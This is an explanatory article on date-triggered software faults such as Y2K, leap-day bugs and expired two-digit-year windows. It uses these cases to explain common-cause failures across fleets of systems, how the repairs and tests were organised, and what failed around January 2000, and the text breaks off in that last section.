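# Y2K, leap seconds and GPS rollovers as precedents for many systems failing at once

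## How can one date endanger thousands of unconnected systems?

The year-2000 problem, or Y2K, was a family of software faults caused by writing years with two digits, so that 2000 looked like 1900. It is the best-known example of a wider class of faults, which also arise from leap days, from leap seconds (single seconds that timekeepers occasionally insert to keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation) and from the week counter of the Global Positioning System (GPS), which restarts about every twenty years. All of them are latent defects, which do no harm until a condition called the trigger activates them. Here the trigger is a date or a clock value. Clocks everywhere reach the same value at about the same time, so such a defect can cause synchronized failure, in which many unconnected systems fail at or near the same moment.

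A small precedent for Y2K came at the end of 1996, when two aluminium smelters had the same computer failure. Both used a program, written by computer staff at the aluminium company Comalco, that made no provision for the 366th day of a leap year. At midnight on New Year's Eve, production stopped at Tiwai Point, in the far south of New Zealand. The general manager told the New Zealand Press Association that all 660 process-control computers had hung at once; *Happy Leap Day!* (Gergely, 2024) reprints the report at length. Staff ran the smelting lines by hand through the night and restored normal production by mid-afternoon, but five smelting cells had overheated beyond repair, and replacing them would cost more than NZ$1 million. Two hours after the first stoppage, when it was midnight in Tasmania, the same problem appeared at the Bell Bay smelter.

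*What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) quotes the arithmetic from a 1999 report by the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body under United Nations auspices. The program subtracted the day's number in the year from 366. In an ordinary year, the result falls from 365 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December. On the last day of a leap year, the result is 0. The program accepted only positive numbers, so the whole control system shut down.

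The Center's account conflicts with the press report. It puts the first plant in Western Australia, then a few lines later calls it the New Zealand plant. It also says the Tasmanian staff heard of the shutdown in time to prevent their own with a manual override. The press report is clearly the better evidence on the location, because it dates from about a week after the event and names both the plant and its manager. *Computer-Related Risks* (Neumann, 2000), a long catalogue of computer mishaps, follows it too. What happened in Tasmania is less certain. The press report says that the fault struck there but mentions no damage, so perhaps the computers did stop and forewarned staff took over by hand. Only the Center gives the exact formula. IndustryWeek's *The Real Year 2000 Nightmare* (2004) reports only that the program failed to recognize 366 as a valid date.

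### How computers keep the date

In a computer clock, a quartz crystal usually drives a counter, as *Embedded Systems and Y2K* explains. In the first IBM PCs, according to Thomas, circuits reduced the crystal's 14.3 million cycles a second to about 1.19 million pulses a second. Every 65,536 pulses, or about 18 times a second, the hardware interrupted the processor and the operating system moved the time forward.

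Software can store a date and time in two ways. It can use calendar fields, with separate numbers for the year, month, day and so on. These are easy to print and read, but any program that calculates with them needs the rules of the calendar, such as how long each month is, which years are leap years and when to carry from one field into the next. Or it can store a single count of days, seconds or smaller units from a starting date, which makes finding the time between two dates a simple subtraction. Multics, an operating system designed in the 1960s, counted microseconds from the beginning of 1901. According to a first-hand account at Multicians, the count did not start in 1900 because 1900 was a century year without a leap day. A count also has a largest value, and past it the number may become nonsensical or restart from its lowest value, which is called a rollover.

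A date error can sit in a program for years without a symptom. The smelter formula gives a usable answer on every day except one in each leap year, so daily use provides almost no evidence that it is correct. Hardware failures are usually spread out over time. Two identical pumps wear at different rates, depending on load and chance, so they rarely break in the same hour. But two copies of a program do the same thing when given the same input, and every copy gets the same date. Engineers call all the deployed systems that share a component, design or supplier a fleet, and a single date can affect the whole fleet.

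Owners may not know that their systems share code with others. On 29 February 1992, UUPC, a mail program for PCs, hung the machines it ran on. Its author traced the trouble to a date-conversion routine supplied with Borland C++ 2.0, a popular compiler. A Windows newsreader built with the same compiler also locked up, possibly for the same reason. Neumann, who collected both reports, adds that UUPC's author tried to warn users by mail that Saturday, but many got the message only on Sunday or Monday, when they found their PCs hung.

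### Common causes and cascades

Reliability engineers call what happened at the smelters a common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as multiple failures of components from shared root causes. The failures don't cause one another, as they do in a cascade, where one system fails because it depends on another that has failed. IndustryWeek gives an example of a cascade from car making, where the three or four main seat suppliers also supply one another and hold no spare stock. If one of them fails to deliver a part, seat production stops, even if every other supplier's computers are working.

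Cascades and common-cause failures need different remedies. Stocks of parts and a second supplier will stop a cascade, but they may do nothing against a common cause, since the second supplier may be running the same program.

A common cause can also start a cascade. Bill Swanton, a manufacturing analyst, told IndustryWeek that date faults in factories are like bee stings, because one or two won't kill but a thousand at the same time will hurt. He said a plant that loses a fifth of its capacity passes the loss down its supply chain. Tech Design Forum's *Near misses don't teach the right lessons* reports a talk in which Thomas made a similar argument about GPS. Losing the signal might not disable any single system, but many would work less well at once, and because they depend on one another, they could then all crash.

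The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*, a study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, breaks that chain of events into four steps for embedded systems, the computers built into equipment such as lifts and pumps. The chip must rely on a built-in date, its date handling must be wrong, its function must depend on the century, and its failure must have critical effects elsewhere. The study judged the first step unlikely and each later one less likely still. Figures from the food company Kraft, which Thomas also quotes, also suggest that date faults were rare. Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10% used dates at all. Of those 83, 4% had a date-related problem, or about three machines. Even so, Kraft classed all its controllers as mission critical, because it would have to stop any process it could not monitor.

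The usual protection against a failed machine is a spare. If a main unit and its backup each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that benefit depends on the failures being independent. "Redundancy is no help here," the Cooperation Center wrote of industrial controllers, because the backup has a similar design and the date will affect it in the same way as the primary. Nuclear engineers account for this in their analyses. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020), a study of the system that shuts down a reactor, assumes that the redundant divisions have one manufacturer and identical software, and therefore includes software failures that disable every division together.

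### A thousand systems

If 1,000 systems each have an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, an average of 10 fail per year. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, so most years have between 7 and 13 failures. A year with 20 or more happens only about once every 300 years, so a small repair team can keep up indefinitely.

Now suppose that the same 1,000 systems share one defect, and that a trigger with a 1% chance of occurring in any year makes them all fail. The average is still 10 failures a year, but all 1,000 systems fail in about one year in a hundred and none fail in the rest, so the standard deviation is now about 100. Comparing average failure rates won't distinguish the two fleets, and anyone who goes by recent experience will probably prefer the second, because it has a 90% chance of running for a decade without a failure.

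A calendar trigger differs from this example in that the date is certain to come. The shared program may or may not contain the defect, but people can reduce that uncertainty beforehand by reading the code or setting a test machine's clock forward.

Most real fleets have both independent and common-cause failures. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If Q is the chance that one component fails, then βQ is the chance that the whole group fails together, and (1 − β)Q is the chance that the component fails alone. With β at 0.1, about nine of the 1,000 systems fail in a typical year, and all 1,000 fail in one year in a thousand, so the average is again 10 failures a year.

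For a main unit with one identical backup, the chance of losing both is roughly βQ + [(1 − β)Q]². Extra backups shrink only the second term. For realistic values of β, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a case study of nuclear control equipment, gave one set of processors a β of 0.123 for hardware and 0.568 for software. If each unit has a 1% chance of failing, a figure chosen here only for easy arithmetic, those values give:

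| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that two identical units both fail | Chance that four identical units all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.123 (hardware) | about 1 in 765 | about 1 in 813 |
| 0.568 (software) | about 1 in 175 | about 1 in 176 |
| 1 (every failure shared) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

With the software value, going from two units to four adds almost no protection. Both β values deserve some caution because they came from scoring the design's features against a table rather than counting failures, and the study assumed no diversity in the software.

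The model is also crude. In the version described in *Beta Factor Model*, a page of the software vendor PTC's manual, every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. More detailed models, such as the one in *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems with coloured Petri nets* (2014), include shared causes that affect only part of a group. Analysts also have to decide which components belong to the group. A report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes components with similarities such as manufacturer, maintenance and environment. According to the report, uncertainty in the modelling can sometimes lead analysts to overstate the danger.

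### What pulls the failures apart

Systems that share a defect and a trigger date still seldom fail at exactly the same moment, most obviously because they are in different time zones. Neumann describes what he calls a "distributed time bomb" in the Michigan Terminal System, an operating system for large computers. In November 1989 it crashed at the University of Newcastle upon Tyne when its count of days overflowed, 32,768 days after 1 March 1900. Installations on the US east coast crashed five hours later, and others followed across the country.

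When a fault depends on local time, a few hours' warning can be enough to protect places in later time zones. On 1 November 1992 the clocks in a line of Tandem computers failed at 3 p.m. local time, first in New Zealand, where they disrupted the cash machines and shop payment terminals of the bank Westpac. Similar failures appeared in one time zone after another for four hours. Engineers then found the bug and issued a fix before it was 3 p.m. in Europe. Some sites in later zones had set their clocks forward past the hour, and others had set them back two years. It helped that the day was a Sunday. Neumann's list of pre-2000 news includes an Indonesian plan to wait and see what happened in New Zealand, then fix any problems quickly. Such a plan works only for programs that use local time, because a counter that runs on universal time reaches its limit everywhere at once.

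Some programs process dates years before they arrive. According to a recollection in Neumann's catalogue, software that made 25-year projections was already failing on year-2000 dates in 1975, and five-year planning programs were at risk by 1995. These early failures spread the damage over decades and served as warnings.

A machine that is switched off when the date changes is affected only once it is turned on again. Thomas explains that many PCs went wrong at their first start-up after the century changed, so a computer left off over the holiday would fail when its owner returned to work. This spreads the failures out, although it could also concentrate them on the first working morning.

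Differences between installations are the main reason that systems sharing the same software don't all fail at once. At midnight on 28 February 1999, the editorial PCs at the *New Zealand Herald* locked up, showing the non-existent date of 29 February 1999. Barton (1999), in *Y2K*, reports that this followed an extensive year-2000 upgrade of the paper's software, which ran on IBM's OS/2 operating system. IBM had not seen the problem before, and other New Zealand sites using OS/2 had no trouble that night. The difference apparently lay in the Herald's own set-up, but nobody could identify it.

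Using diverse software gives only limited protection, because programmers who share no code can still make the same mistake. Gergely recounts that on 29 February 2024, card payments failed at the Swedish supermarket chain ICA, the Colombian airline Avianca printed tickets with the wrong date, police in four Japanese prefectures could not issue driving licences, and a new racing game crashed. There is no sign that these systems had any software in common. In New Zealand, by contrast, petrol pumps refused cards for more than ten hours because of a fault that Code of Matt's *List of 2024 Leap Day Bugs* (2024) traces to one supplier, Invenco, which then sent corrected software to its payment terminals around the world.

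## How did the year 2000 break programs, and how were they repaired?

Programmers in the 1960s wrote 68 for 1968 to save space. Much of their data was stored on punched cards with 80 columns, and leaving out the century freed two columns for every date, or 7.5% of a card that held three dates. Thomas, who led Y2K services at the consultancy Deloitte & Touche in the 1990s, thinks it was a sensible choice at the time.

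Programmers kept using two-digit years long after storage became cheap. New software had to exchange data with old software. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, says that handling both formats took extra work, which slowed the change to four digits. Few programmers expected their code to stay in use long enough for two-digit years to cause errors. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written such programs himself and had never imagined they would last more than a few years.

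### Sums without a century

Two-digit years cause no errors when every date in a calculation falls in the same century. The fault appears when a program compares a date before 2000 with one in 2000 or later. For a seven-year loan from 1 July 1998 to 1 July 2005, the program calculates 05 − 98 and gets −93, or 93 if the result goes into a field with no room for a minus sign. At 5% simple interest on $1,000, the borrower should pay $350 in interest. Over 93 years the interest comes to $4,650, and over −93 years the lender owes the borrower that amount. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem uses the same two dates and gives the possible wrong answers as 93 or −7, depending on the program, though the −7 is harder to explain.

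Two-digit years also cause less obvious errors in sorting. Many files stored dates in the order year, month, day so that sorting them as numbers would put them in chronological order. With two-digit years, 31 December 1999 is 991231 and 1 January 2000 is 000101, so the January record moves to the front of the file. A program that reads the last record to find a customer's latest payment will get the one from December. The program doesn't crash, so the mistake may go unnoticed until other programs have used the wrong balance.

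Expiry checks could fail years before 2000 because they handle future dates. In 1997, a faulty card terminal compared an expiry year of 00 with the current year, 97, and rejected the card as expired. Thomas repeats a story that in the late 1980s the British retailer Marks and Spencer turned away a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900.

Storing years as two digits could cause errors even when no date fell in the 2000s. In 1992 Mary Bandar, a 104-year-old in Winona in the United States, received an invitation to join a class for four-year-olds. Her birth year was on file as 88, so her age came out as 92 − 88 = 4.

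### Clocks, markers and leap years

Many PCs had a separate fault in their clocks. From the IBM PC AT onwards, a battery-powered chip kept the time while the machine was off. The chip advanced only the last two digits of the year and never changed the century, which was stored in a separate memory location, normally as 19. On the first start-up after the century turned, the BIOS (the built-in software that starts a PC) could therefore read 19 and 00 and pass the year 1900 to the operating system, DOS. DOS accepted only years from 1980 to 2099 and reset any other year to 1980.

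Many of these machines worked normally once somebody had set the right date by hand. If nobody did, every restart reset the date to the same day in 1980. Files from different days then carried identical dates, which confused backups, and new records went to the front of date-ordered files, where later processing missed them. Leaving a PC running over midnight didn't always avoid the problem, because if a time-critical program had switched off the processor's interrupts at that moment, the DOS clock stopped and the machine had to reread the date from the chip afterwards.

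BIOS makers had handled the century in different ways, so two similar PCs could behave differently. Some versions treated the years 00 to 79 as 2000 to 2079 and had no trouble. One version of the Award BIOS from 1994–95 accepted only the years 1994 to 1999 and reset any other year to a date in 1994. No software could override this, so owners had to replace the BIOS or the whole PC. Thomas could not find out why Award had designed it that way. Another BIOS maker, American Megatrends, defined a compliant clock as one that continues past 1999 and goes back to 1980 only after 2099. The definition is in an index of Y2K reports that Neumann kept at SRI, a research institute in California.

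Some programs used 99 to mean something other than a year. A programmer could mark the end of a file with a dummy record dated 99, which would sort after all the real ones, and have the program stop when it reached that value. In 1999 real records were also dated 99, so the program would stop at the first of these and ignore the rest. Other programs used 00 to mark records to skip, and in 2000 they could skip valid ones.

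Other programmers got the leap-year rule wrong. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400. So 2000 had a 29 February, although 1900 did not. Programmers who knew only the first part of the rule got 2000 right by luck, but those who knew the exception for centuries and not the 400-year rule wrote programs that would reject 29 February 2000 or call it 1 March. Thomas's teams never found a PC with this fault, though some clients insisted on checking for it.

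### Finding every date

Most of the individual repairs were easy. *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies from the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, describes the problem as massive and complex but not technically challenging. The hard part was finding every date in millions of lines of code, because missing a single one could undo the rest of the work.

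Repair work therefore began with an inventory. For each system, an agency had to record which part of its business relied on it, which programming languages it used, who owned it, and every other system it exchanged data with. The agency also had to find out whether anyone still had the source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit. A system without source code usually could not be repaired and had to be replaced.

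Few organizations had such a list. No US federal agency had a complete one before Y2K, according to the head of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which ran the US effort (GAO, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, 2000). Private firms were not obviously better. Thomas once asked 60 departmental IT directors of a large British group whether they could rebuild their key systems without introducing errors, and none was confident. Programmers had changed copies in their own directories without keeping notes, and had since left. Equipment outside the computer department was even harder to count. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. In June 1998 the building firm Bovis wrote to warn the owners of 870 buildings that systems from heating to burglar alarms might fail.

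The next step, assessment, was deciding what to repair first. GAO told agencies to rank their systems by how much harm a failure would do and how soon it was likely to happen. Programs that looked years ahead might fail well before 2000. Agencies then marked each system for conversion, replacement or retirement. They also had to write contingency plans for the critical systems, including ways of doing the work by hand.

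Many agencies reached this point late. GAO wanted repairs finished by mid-1998 to leave time for testing. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 main departments and agencies had completed their assessments, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the estimated cost. Australian agencies were also behind. The Australian National Audit Office's *Managing the Year 2000 Problem* (1997), which draws on questionnaires from 74 government agencies, found that most had started their inventories but had not got far, and that few had done comprehensive testing.

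### Three kinds of repair

Date expansion was the most thorough repair. Programmers added the century to every date in the programs and stored files, so 05 − 98 became 2005 − 1998 and years were no longer ambiguous. But every system that exchanged dates with the expanded one had to accept the longer format too. These systems could not all change on the same day, so programmers wrote small conversion programs called bridges, which added or removed the century as data passed between old and new systems.

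Windowing kept the stored two-digit years and had the program apply a rule each time it used one, such as reading 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. With this rule, 05 becomes 2005 and 98 becomes 1998, so the loan again lasts seven years. However, the program could not represent any year before 1920 or after 2019. A customer born in 1915 would seem to have been born in 2015.

The window also had to match in every connected system. Suppose one company used the rule above, and its supplier read everything up to 50 as 20xx. The supplier could send a contract with the end year 35, meaning 2035, and the company's computer would read it as 1935. Some programmers used a sliding window, which moved forward each year. This avoids a fixed end date, but it can change how a program reads old records. A birth year stored as 20 is read as 1920 until the window moves far enough, and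 then as 2020.

Many companies preferred to buy a new system. Thomas says suppliers and consultants often recommended this because it earned them more. Buyers then found it hard to resist adding features, so the projects grew and ran late. Because the deadline could not move, some companies cut testing short, and their new systems later failed in ways the public seldom connected with Y2K.

| Method | Cost | Main weaknesses |
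|---|---|---|
| Date expansion | High, because programs, files and connected systems all had to change | Needed long testing and close coordination with other organizations |
| Windowing | Lower, with many small changes to programs and none to the data | Easy to miss a place, had to match in connected systems, and stopped working when the window ended |
| Replacement | The price of a new system, often with extra features | Projects overran, and testing suffered as the deadline approached |

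### Setting the clock forward

GAO expected testing to take more than a year and use over half of each agency's Y2K budget. A repair to one program could break another that relied on it, so programs also had to be tested together. In an IBM scheme that GAO gives as an example, testers began with a single program, then combined related programs, then tested the whole system, and finally ran it on live data. GAO later drafted a separate guide to testing. According to Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998), it began with the underlying infrastructure and finished with end-to-end tests, which follow a piece of work through every system that handles it.

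The most direct test was to set the clock forward. Testers at London's Millennium Dome, for example, set its computers to 23:55 on 31 December 1999 and watched what happened at midnight. Programs get the date from a clock that people can change, so anyone with a spare computer could test 1 January 2000 in 1997, whereas an engineer can't create a great flood to test a dam. Tests of this kind shut down a Swedish nuclear reactor and locked the gates of a Chrysler car plant.

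As well as the midnight that began 2000, testers had to try 29 February and the end of that year, since a program could go wrong on day 366. Many PCs failed only at start-up, so a test that left the machine running could miss the fault. GAO also asked for backward time testing, presumably to check that repaired programs still handled dates in the 1990s.

Setting the clock forward to test a working system could itself do damage. Passwords and software licences could expire, and the system could record real transactions with dates years in the future. The SRI index has an entry on the risks of this method. GAO therefore advised agencies to build a separate test facility with copies of their databases, but that was expensive, and a copy never matches the real system exactly. Industrial equipment was also a problem because devices attached to a controller sometimes had their own clocks, which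 would stay in the present when testers moved the controller's clock forward.

Large organizations had to choose which combinations of systems to test. For each main mission, the US Defense Department traced the path that information took through its systems and tested everything on that path together. It called each path a "thin line". The department reported 36 operational evaluations, 31 major end-to-end tests and 56 large integration tests. The Department of Housing and Urban Development ranked its data connections by risk, then tested the riskiest ones and those with outside partners, using both the current date and future dates.

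Testing could not find every error, and repairs introduced new ones. GAO's rule of thumb was that formal testing catches 80–90% of software errors and the rest appear in use. According to the SRI index, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, threatened about 1,000 taxpayers by mistake because of a Y2K repair.

### Four rules for a repaired system

A buyer who asked whether a product was "Y2K compliant" needed to know what the supplier meant by it. The British Standards Institution's *A Definition of Year 2000 Conformity Requirements*, which came out in January 1997, gave both sides a common definition. Its drafting committee drew on firms such as BT and the computer maker ICL, as well as the National Health Service. In shortened form, the rules were:

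1. No value of the current date may interrupt the system's operation.
2. Functions that use dates must behave consistently before, during and after 2000.
3. Wherever a system stores or exchanges a date, the century must be either explicit or clear from an unambiguous rule.
4. The system must treat 2000 as a leap year.

The notes to the second rule forbid using special values such as 99 to mean "end of file". The document also tells buyers to distinguish between a supplier's claim of conformity and the supplier's ability to demonstrate it.

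Contracts and audit standards increasingly cited these rules, although they never had the force of a formal standard. In June 1998 a British MP asked why the original version was deficient on real-time requirements. The minister, Barbara Roche, replied that it was only a published document and that the institution was reviewing it after the telecommunications industry had questioned how to interpret it (Hansard, 1998).

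The third rule allowed windowing, which the notes give as an example. The notes also let organizations limit the range of dates to the expected life of the equipment, even though the first rule, taken literally, should exclude any program that would stop working in 2020. A system with a window that closed at the end of 2019 could therefore conform fully if its owner expected to have scrapped it by then, just as programmers in the 1960s had expected their software to be scrapped before 2000.

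### The windows that closed in 2020

Windowing was probably very common, though the evidence is thin. O'Gara (2020) quotes an estimate from New Scientist that 80% of the computers repaired in 1999 were fixed with windowing instead of a rewrite. The estimate comes without a method and covers only the last year of the work, when people were most likely to choose the quick option. The same article quotes Dylan Mulvin, who called windowing "the worst of all possible solutions" because it only postponed the problem.

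Ducklin explains in *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* why programmers chose this fix anyway. A program that read 00 as 2000 could no longer represent 1900, but many programs never needed to, and its owners gained a year to repair it properly. They could do the same again at the end of 2000, or just as easily gain twenty years at once.

Several systems failed as 2020 began. *The pull of the present* (2020) quotes a list from New Scientist that includes thousands of cash registers from the Polish firm Novitus, which could not print receipts because of a fault in their clocks. The wrestling game WWE 2K20 stopped working at midnight on 1 January, and its developers issued a patch within a day. The timing of both failures fits an expired window, but the list doesn't include the faulty code, so other explanations are possible.

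The fault in Splunk, a program that companies use to search the logs of their other computers, is much better documented. Splunk's *Timestamp recognition of dates with two-digit years fails beginning January 1, 2020* includes the faulty lines. To recognize a two-digit year, the program looked for a 9, a 0 or a 1 followed by another digit, which covers only 1990 to 2019. From 1 January 2020, an unpatched copy would give new data the wrong date and might then delete it too early or keep it too long. The only way to correct the dates afterwards was to install the patch and load the data again.

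The company found the fault in time to warn its customers. Its patch added a 2 to the list of permitted first digits, so the software now accepts years up to 2029 and will have the same problem in 2030. A second pattern in the same file recognized dates written as a count of seconds since the start of 1970. It was due to fail in September 2020, when the count reached 1.6 billion. The patch raised the limit to 1.7 billion, which the count passed in November 2023.

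New York's parking meters were the most widely reported failure, but they are a doubtful example. All of the city's roughly 14,000 meters stopped taking cards. The city's transport department said the software had an "established end date" of 1 January 2020 that the vendor never updated, according to CBS News' *Parking Meters Across NYC Not Accepting Credit Cards*. The manufacturer, Flowbird, instead blamed a configuration error in which an anti-fraud setting had disabled card payments, according to NYC DOT's *DOT Issues Update on Credit Card Payment Outage at Municipal Parking Meters* (2020).

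Ducklin also doubts that this was a Y2K fault. He argues that a 100-year error should have appeared on New Year's Day, whereas he understood that the meters failed on 2 January. Flowbird's statement gives the date as 1 January, so that argument fails. Even so, the city's and the manufacturer's accounts both suggest that somebody deliberately set an end date and then forgot it, which is different from a program misreading the century.

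Whatever the cause, the same problem appeared at the same time in dozens of American cities that used these meters, including Washington, Austin and Las Vegas. Flowbird had a fix almost immediately, but workers had to reconfigure the meters on the street. By 3 January they had finished about 1,750 of New York's, and the city expected the rest to take nearly another week.

### What made organizations act

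Technical staff understood the problem well before their employers did much about it. In a British survey of 535 organizations in May 1995, which Thomas quotes from a parliamentary briefing, 70% of IT managers but only 15% of senior managers were fully aware of it. Just 8% of the organizations had carried out a full audit. The Senate committee blamed the slow response partly on other business competing for attention and partly on a reluctance to be associated with a repair that might fail.

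Auditors were probably the strongest influence on British companies. By 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients saying they would need assurance about every critical system. Without it, the auditors might not be able to approve the accounts on the basis that the company would stay in business. Boards could not ignore this warning as they could a memo from their IT department. Companies then demanded assurances from their suppliers, which put pressure on firms that no auditor had contacted.

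The repair effort also caused some waste. Suppliers took advantage of it to make customers buy upgrades they didn't need, and a few refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

Visa used fines to press its member banks to fix card terminals. About 10% of terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999, so Visa first asked the banks to stop issuing such cards. That kept the cards working but took away the reason to repair the terminals. In January 1997, Visa announced monthly fines, to begin after April, for banks that still had problems. Thomas gives the maximum as £10,000 a month, but a news report he quotes gives a range of £600 to £100,000, depending on the volume of business. At the time, an estimated 1.3 million outlets worldwide could not accept the new cards.

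In the US government, publicity created pressure to make repairs. Congress held more than 100 hearings in four years, and a House subcommittee graded each agency with a report card. The Energy Department said that such grades got the attention of its senior managers. In February 1998 the president set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which aimed to prevent any disruption to critical federal systems. The Council also organized more than 25 working groups for sectors such as electricity and telecommunications. That October, Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funds. The share of critical systems that agencies reported as compliant rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% by December 1999.

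The agencies reported those percentages themselves, but auditors checked some of the work. GAO published over 160 reports and statements on Y2K, and auditors inside the Defense Department produced more than 200.

Britain relied more on persuasion. Taskforce 2000, a joint body of government and industry, began raising awareness among private firms in 1996. After the 1997 election, the Labour government set up Action 2000, a fully official body whose budget grew from £1 million to £17 million. In 1998 the government also set aside £70 million to help small and medium-sized businesses learn to find and repair faults.

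The International Y2K Cooperation Center started late, in February 1999, with funding from the World Bank. It had no power to give orders, and it described its work mainly as passing on information (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). It sent bulletins about every ten days to national coordinators in more than 170 countries and took part in 45 regional conferences. A country that had not yet begun work could learn from the bulletins and conferences which equipment others had tested and what they had found.

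Companies were less willing to share what they knew. In the United States, a firm that told others a product was safe might face a lawsuit if the product then failed. Competitors also worried that comparing test results might violate antitrust law. As a result, many firms probably tested the same equipment separately and kept the results to themselves. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which became law in October 1998, was meant to change this by giving firms limited protection when they shared information about Y2K.

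According to the President's Council, the Act led to more disclosure. Several large telephone companies offered to share information with smaller ones, and electricity industry leaders held regional meetings where local distributors could learn about problems with embedded chips and how to test for them. This is reasonable evidence that firms talked more after the Act, but it comes from the body in charge of the effort, and it doesn't establish how much they would have shared anyway with only 14 months left. Some sharing had begun before the Act. The Food and Drug Administration's clearinghouse on medical equipment was already open by then, and it received about 317,000 inquiries between April 1998 and September 1999.

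### What the repairs cost

Nobody knows how much the repairs cost in total. Thomas estimates $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide but says this range is not well evidenced. The International Y2K Cooperation Center put spending by private organizations at about $200 billion. It also published country estimates from the market research company IDC, including $34 billion for the United States, $2.5 billion for Italy and $100 million for Venezuela. The American figure looks very small beside either world total, but IDC's numbers are labeled "1999", so they may cover only that year.

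A common figure for Australia's Y2K costs is A$12 billion. In 1997, however, the Australian National Audit Office found that fewer than half of the government agencies it surveyed could estimate their total cost, and that those estimates followed no consistent method. Any national total for the period must rest partly on such estimates.

The main difficulty in measuring Y2K spending is deciding what to count, and better bookkeeping would not have solved it. If a company spent $10 million on a new accounting system in 1998, some of that was for Y2K, some was for features it wanted anyway, and some was for a replacement it would have needed by 2001. Different firms might report anything from none of that sum to all of it as Y2K spending.

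The Center tried to compare countries by dividing their spending by their number of telephone lines, which it used as a rough guide to the number of computer systems. The United States spent about $195 per line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Across the 50 countries compared, the figure ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center suggested that countries more dependent on computers had spent proportionately more, and that some countries' costs were more visible than others'.

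The price of repairing business software on large computers fell from a usual estimate of $1 to $2 a line in 1996 to a few cents. Date faults follow a small number of patterns, so software companies could write tools that searched old code for two-digit years and corrected many of them automatically. People had expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 a line by 1998, and retired specialists in COBOL, an old business programming language, did return to work for high pay. The IRS had at least 62 million lines to check, which would cost $62 million to $124 million at $1 to $2 a line, but less than $2 million at three cents a line.

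The fall in price helped those who had started late. By 1999 they could buy tools that had not existed a year earlier and skip testing equipment that others had already found harmless. The countries that depended most on computers had started early and paid to develop the tools.

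## What failed in and around January 2000?

Hundreds of systems still failed around the turn of the year, although their owners fixed most of them within hours or days. Nobody has a full count, and the two main official lists, both from February 2000, have large gaps.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000), published on 3 February, lists more than 50 types of confirmed fault. Most were in government services, followed by hospitals. The final list omits, without explanation, 12 countries that had entries in an earlier draft, including Australia, Canada, Russia and the United Kingdom. Nextgov's *Y2K global glitch list complete* reproduces that draft.

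The second list is an appendix to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath*, dated 29 February 2000. The committee drew on news services and other sources it considered reliable, but it could not verify every report or confirm that Y2K was the cause. Its list therefore probably includes some failures that had nothing to do with dates, while the Center's list leaves out real failures. Even simple counts differ between sources. The Senate list has 800 slot machines shutting down in Delaware, while BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* gives the number as just over 150.

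Many failures never reached either list. Companies had no reason to publicize a fault they had already fixed. Senator Bob Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said that some people abroad had kept quiet out of embarrassment and that others had later denied real problems (Deseret News). The committee cites surveys that found failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain and more than 15% of small businesses in France, far more than anyone listed individually.

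The countries with the most entries may simply have had the strictest reporting rules. Japan reported 47 faults and Sweden 87. On a call between national coordinators, Japan's representative said institutions there had to report anything that might be related to Y2K. The Center's director replied that most other governments had perhaps collected only the serious cases (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (2000)).

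### The card terminals of 28 December

The first widely noticed failure came on 28 December 1999, when card terminals in British shops began rejecting cards. The electronics firm Racal had made the terminals, and the bank HSBC had installed them only that summer. The bank's explanation, quoted in the Irish Times' *UK retailers hit by Y2K bug while airlines are upbeat*, was that the terminals checked dates four working days ahead. On 28 December they compared that day with 1 January 2000, read the second date as 1900 and stopped working. The fault would clear itself on 1 January, when both dates would fall in the same year.

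HSBC counted 20,000 affected terminals, 14,000 that it had supplied and 6,000 supplied by other banks, so the often-repeated figure of 10,000 is probably too low. Most of the about 180,000 Racal terminals in use were unaffected because they did not use polling, in which the bank's computers regularly contact a terminal to exchange data (The Register (1999)). Shopkeepers could get round the fault by telephoning for authorization or pressing a series of keys, according to The Caterer's *Millennium bug strikes early* (1999). Retailers still claimed to have lost $5 million in sales, according to a news report that Thomas quotes.

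### The failures at midnight

A Y2K patch caused the most serious failure at midnight itself. Just after midnight Greenwich Mean Time (7 p.m. in Washington), a ground station that processed information from US spy satellites stopped working. The satellites themselves stayed under control, according to the Pentagon's first account, reprinted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 2000). John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, explained that the station was in constant use and had no duplicate to test on, so staff had tested the patch in segments, which worked individually but not together (Inside Defense).

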